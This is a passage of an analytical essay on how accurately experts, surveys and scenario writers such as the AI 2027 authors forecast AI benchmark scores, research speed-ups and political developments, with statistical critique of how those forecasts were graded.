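A more senior group did much worse on a similar question. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes leading AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

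That score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader commented on the institute's article that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different problems. By that count, GPT-5.2 solved only two more than those four models had together.

Five correct answers out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58% (a 95% interval). A model with a true success rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of solving five or more problems in one test. If five such models each took an independent test, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is 22%. The question was about the best score by any model, so the experts should have allowed for the possibility that one would score high by chance.

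Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Todd gives the record at the end of 2025 as 53%. That would be eight correct answers on a set of 15 problems, and a model with a true success rate of 14% would get eight or more right less than once in 2,000 tests.

FrontierMath allows a closer comparison between the survey and the panel. The AI Digest participants' median forecast for the score at the end of 2025 was 40%. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, about seven months after the survey closed, and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most other members' forecasts. The panel had seen more progress and was forecasting a date a year later, yet mostly expected a lower score. Its seniority and expertise were clearly not enough to make its forecasts better than the survey's. The survey's participants may have done better because they extended recent trends, or because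 people who read an AI newsletter and fill in its survey expect more of AI.

Both groups made large errors when the record was close to zero. The record on LiveCodeBench Pro was about 7%, and the experts' forecast for 2026 was at least 19 points too low. The survey participants who answered before o3 started from a FrontierMath record of 2%, and the Hypermind crowd had started from 7% on MATH. Forecasters have little trend to extend when scores are near zero, so extending trends may have helped the survey's participants mainly on benchmarks where scores had already begun to rise.

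### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared what superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and he himself had predicted with 18 months of results. He concluded that company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, and only a little. He went back to informal predictions from an article he had published in March 2025, of which he judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow. He then checked the formal forecasts he had made for the panel. Besides a revenue forecast, these were:

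| Measure | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

He counts three of the five as within his ranges and the first two in the table as much too slow.

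The largest error Todd describes is in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November settled another. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a wide gap between problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

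His choice of forecasts makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. Most of them have deadlines at the end of 2026 or later. A result can prove such a forecast too low at any time, but nobody can call it too high until the deadline passes. His revenue forecast, which he thinks might be too optimistic, was still open when he wrote. The same problem affected the grading of Grace's 2016 survey. It makes the tally of five a poor estimate of how often forecasters were too cautious, though it doesn't excuse the FrontierMath forecast, which had already failed by a wide margin.

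The favourable verdict on company leaders needs more caution. Todd suggests that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take between six and 18 months would have done well. This rule counts a prediction as a success even if the event takes three times as long as predicted, and Todd chose the range after seeing the results. Company leaders also make many public predictions, often vaguely defined, so their score depends on which ones the grader picks. Todd mentions that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. To judge whether leaders forecast better than researchers, someone would have to collect all their dated predictions, including those that failed.

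Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Judging progress by proportional gains works only for low scores, since a score of 60% can't double. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, but several of the later ones have not reached their deadlines yet.

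### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, is the best-known forecast from people who expected fast progress. It describes month by month how AI might take over programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were later, so they thought it more likely than not that events would move more slowly than in the scenario.

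Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means equally fast and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall estimate was 0.65. At that pace, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence, which the scenario places in months 21 to 33 after its start, would take place in months 32 to 51, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

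The estimate depends heavily on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 0.58 to 0.66, while treating all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want these to dominate the estimate.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fairer measure of the forecast, because readers in 2025 saw the published curve.

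The lowest score, 17%, was for *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up AI companies' software research. Nobody can observe uplift directly. The forecasters' estimates in early 2025 were too high. They made them before METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. After lowering their estimates, they put uplift at the end of 2025 at about the level they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. One of them explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was so low mainly because they had revised the starting level. Uplift may therefore have grown much faster than the score implies.

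A second grading, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), put the pace higher, at 70% to 90%. But it left out some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Removing a bad miss such as SWE-bench Verified would raise the average even if nothing else had changed, so the two gradings do not by themselves prove that progress sped up.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they had been too cautious about one important measure, the speed-up in progress caused by AI. METR had guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, which on a logarithmic scale is a speed-up of 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.7. The forecasters judged that this was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than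 a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The new estimate is uncertain, however. If Anthropic's pace had increased by a factor of only 1.3, METR's low figure, the same calculation would give a speed-up from AI of about 1.2.

Their dates moved later over 2025, and then *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and to November 2027 in August. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Two revisions in the same direction are too few to prove a bias, but they are what we would expect if Kokotajlo was adjusting too slowly to faster progress.

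### *What 2026 Looks Like* and forecasts outside technology

Kokotajlo used much the same method in 2021 to write *What 2026 Looks Like*. He guessed what would happen in the first year, treated that as settled and went on to the next. He told Collier, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had not been confident that every detail would come true. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* found that the predictions became less accurate with each year, but only gradually, even though each year's guess relied on the previous one.

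Many of the scenario's technical predictions were remarkably good. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, lists among them chatbots that write notes to themselves while working, a largest training run of about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2024, and widespread AI assistants in 2026. However, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI beat human players at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, about three years earlier than the scenario predicted.

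Kokotajlo's predictions about society did much worse. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological communities. None of these happened on the scale he described. *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI companies together under central control by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. The AI Futures Project considers its forecast of public attention to AI its largest error, since the survey it used to measure attention showed no increase.

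Nardo argues that these forecasters succeeded by taking exponential trends seriously when others found the results implausible, and that this skill won't help much with politics, the economy or culture. Trend lines don't predict the outcome of events such as negotiations between the United States and China or a public reaction to job losses, and such events will increasingly determine what happens with AI.

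The AI Digest survey offers some support. Participants expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached only about 0.6%. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models in cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and autonomous action. The median forecasts gave these increases probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to measure skill, and OpenAI sets the ratings itself, but the contrast with the benchmark forecasts is in the direction Nardo expects.

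The division between technical and political forecasts is less clear than Nardo suggests. *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, though it expected this in mid-2024 and the restrictions came in late 2022. *AI 2027* expresses more uncertainty than the earlier scenario, even though it covered a shorter period and took months rather than a weekend to write, and Nardo sees this as a loss of skill. But forecasters have good reason to give wider ranges after so many results fell outside narrow ones.

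More importantly, nobody has compared these political predictions with anyone else's for the same events. Kokotajlo may have been worse at predicting politics than technology only because politics is harder to predict. He may still have done better than most people. Superforecasters would be a natural comparison because they earned their reputation on political questions. One group could forecast what AI will be able to do, and the superforecasters could then forecast how governments would respond to each possible level of ability. If their political forecasts beat those of the AI specialists, that would support Nardo's claim that skill with technical trends does not carry over to politics.
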